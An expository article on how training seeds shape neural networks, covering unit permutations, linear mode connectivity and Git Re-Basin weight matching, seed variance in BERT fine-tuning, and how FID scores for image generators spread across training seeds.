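Part of the difference between two trained networks is the order of their hidden units, and reordering them does not change the function a network computes. Suppose network A has two hidden units, computing $\max(x_1,0)$ and $\max(x_2,0)$, with output weights 1 and −1. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so both networks compute $\max(x_1,0)-\max(x_2,0)$. Averaging their weights gives two identical units with output weights of zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 everywhere. If we swap B's units before averaging, the average is A.

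A barrier on the straight line between two networks can have a trivial cause, but it can also have a deeper one, since copies of one network that split at the start of training also end up with a barrier between them, as the previous section described. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) introduced that test, giving the copies different data augmentation as well as a different data order. Except in a small network for handwritten digits, the highest error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier vanished once the copies had shared the first 3% of training (a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10) or the first 20% (a 50-layer network on ImageNet). The barriers were the same when the CIFAR-10 copies got a full training run after the split, which suggests that the late-splitting copies did not lack a barrier merely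 because they had less time to drift apart.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most networks trained with SGD would lie in a single basin if one reordered their units suitably. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, built methods to search for the right order. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about $10^{3498}$ orderings, so trying them all is impossible, and finding the order that brings the weights of two deep networks as close together as possible is a provably hard problem. Their fastest method settles for a good order instead of the best one:

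1. Pick a hidden layer at random and hold the order of all the others fixed.
2. Match each unit of network B to one of network A so that the weights going in and out of them agree as well as possible overall. For a single layer, standard algorithms solve this exactly.
3. Repeat with other layers until no order changes.

Weight matching reorders the hidden units of one network to line up with those of another, which takes seconds to minutes and needs no data. Ainsworth and colleagues applied it to pairs of networks with different starting weights and different data orders. On handwritten digits, the loss barrier between the two networks disappeared. On CIFAR-10 it disappeared only in networks much wider than usual, and on ImageNet it fell by 67%. Matching also failed early in training, so training produces the single basin where it exists. They also constructed a pair of good solutions that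 no reordering can connect, but SGD didn't find these solutions, so they don't refute the conjecture that SGD solutions share a single basin after reordering. Failing to find a suitable order doesn't refute it either, since there are far too many to check.

Differences in weight scale can also create a large barrier between two solutions. In the two-weight network $f(x)=aux$, the settings $a=10$, $u=0.1$ and $a=0.1$, $u=10$ both compute $f(x)=x$. Halfway between them, both weights are 5.05 and the network computes about $25.5x$. Reordering units cannot help, because there is only one hidden unit. More lopsided settings raise the barrier without limit. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that similar failures occur in larger networks and, under some extra assumptions, persist even when the units can be reordered. It suggests that practical networks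 avoid the problem because SGD reaches only a small part of the set of minima.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates a weak and a strong form of the conjecture. In the weak form, any two networks can be connected by reordering the hidden units of one. In the strong form, each network has a single ordering that connects it to all the others at once. Only the strong form would put all seeds in one basin. The difference matters when merging many networks. Ainsworth and colleagues' method matches each network to the average of the rest, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the average of unmatched networks need not lie in any basin. That paper proposes merging the networks in pairs and then merging the results.

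*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) aims to give the conjecture a theoretical basis, and notes that in earlier experiments the barrier shrank with width and grew with depth. Width was usually thought to help because wider networks offer more possible orderings of their units. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) showed in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that this explanation is incomplete, because very wide networks connect without any reordering. The table gives the loss of accuracy halfway between two independently trained networks of 16 to 32 times the standard width, averaged over three pairs.

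| Network | Data | Accuracy lost, original order (points) | Accuracy lost, after matching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Handwritten digits | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected | Clothing | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Matching the units made things worse in three of the four cases, though the results varied widely between pairs. The cross-entropy loss still had a barrier until Ito and colleagues rescaled the outputs, which changes the network's confidence but not its predicted class.

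A small example shows what happens when the weights of two networks are averaged. Suppose network A computes $f_A=\max(x_1,0)$ with its first hidden unit, network B computes $f_B=\max(x_2,0)$ with its second, and all other weights are zero. Averaging halves the weights going in and out of each unit, so the averaged network computes $\tfrac14(f_A+f_B)$. With $D$ layers of weights, the factor is $2^{-D}$. Ito and colleagues found that wide networks behave almost like this at every layer. Their weight matrices have low rank, so each network uses only a small part of its available space, and the parts that two networks use hardly overlap. When the researchers weakened weight decay, which raises the rank, the effect disappeared.

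In the toy case, the two networks compute completely different functions, yet averaging their weights without reordering their units gives a network that acts as an ensemble of both. The absence of a loss barrier between two networks is therefore poor evidence that their seeds led to the same solution, and comparing their predictions on individual inputs is a better test.

### Language models

Small language models follow the same pattern as image classifiers. Summers and Dinneen trained a three-layer recurrent network on news text 100 times for each source of randomness and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. When only the starting weights varied, perplexity averaged about 75 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and two runs disagreed on 17.3% of their predictions. Changing one bit of one starting weight gave a standard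 deviation of 0.19 and disagreement on 17.7% of predictions.

Many studies of larger language models look only at fine-tuning, in which every run starts from the same pretrained weights. The seed then sets little more than the weights of a new output layer, the order of the examples and the dropout, but it can still matter a great deal. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018, 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing.

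| Model | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For the smaller model, the seeds in the top 15% on one set of sentences were only 0.09 points better than average on another, so choosing the best of many runs would gain almost nothing. The larger model's seeds differed in real quality, so it is sensible to choose the best run, as Dodge and colleagues recommended in 2020. Jordan does not explain why the larger model is less stable, but other researchers have reduced the instability with a gentler learning-rate schedule and longer training.

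Networks that perform similarly on familiar data can perform differently on new kinds of data, so test accuracy on familiar data can't reveal this kind of seed dependence. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet, varying everything the seed controls. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was at most 0.07 percentage points on the standard test images and on a newer set collected in the same way. The variance was at least six times larger on three sets of images of a different kind. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues reported a similar pattern for BERT, with fine-tuned runs that scored about the same on ordinary test data but differed on new kinds of sentence.

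Studying how the seed affects a language model's full training requires many compute-intensive runs. The PolyPythias models (2025) are one attempt at this, a family of small language models trained from several seeds at each size. In PolyPythias, changing the seed changes the data order as well as the starting weights, so comparing models across seeds does not isolate the effect of initialisation.

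### Image generators

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of a model that generates images from random noise, each with a different seed. They scored every copy on ten separate batches of generated images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the distribution of generated images is from that of real ones, so lower is better. The average score was 34.74. The standard deviation was 0.44 across retrained models and 0.14 across batches of images from the same model, a ratio of 3.2. Papers that report an error bar usually compute it from new images alone, which leaves out the larger source of variation.

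Unlike Picard's, this spread comes mostly from real differences between networks. Averaging over ten batches of images reduces the sampling noise to about $0.14/\sqrt{10}=0.04$, a tenth of the spread between training seeds.

The training seed sets the starting weights, the data order and the fresh noise that this kind of model adds to its training images at every step. Dufour and colleagues varied each one alone while fixing the other two:

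| What differed between training runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Noise added during training | 0.34 |
| Starting weights | 0.29 |
| Data order | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.44 |
| None (hardware randomness only) | 0.05 |

Independent sources would add up to about 0.50, so these overlap, but much less than the sources that Summers and Dinneen compared in classifiers. The last row also contrasts with their one-bit result. Rounding differences in the GPUs left the final weights 5% to 6% of their length apart, but changed the score less than generating new images did. Dufour and colleagues cite earlier work in which independently trained models of this kind turned the same noise into nearly the same image. This suggests that training these models is more stable than training a classifier, though FID describes a whole set of images and cannot show whether individual images changed.

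Larger models were no more consistent across seeds. Across four sizes and training lengths up to two million steps, the standard deviation stayed between 0.7% and 2.1% of the average score. Kernel noise should shrink with width, but training noise continues throughout a run. These runs varied all three sources of randomness together, so the experiment doesn't show whether the variation due to the starting weights shrinks in larger models.

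In the largest model, the best seed reached after one million training steps the score that the worst seed reached only after two million. Stopping weak runs early would not reliably identify the best seeds, because the ranking after 200,000 steps correlated only 0.39 to 0.61 with the final ranking. The ranking also depends on the settings used to generate images. Dufour and colleagues tuned the guidance strength, which controls how closely each image follows its requested category, separately for each seed. This halved the relative spread, but 8 of the 25 seeds moved by at least five places in the ranking. They advise treating any difference in FID below about 2% as inconclusive unless it holds up over several training seeds.
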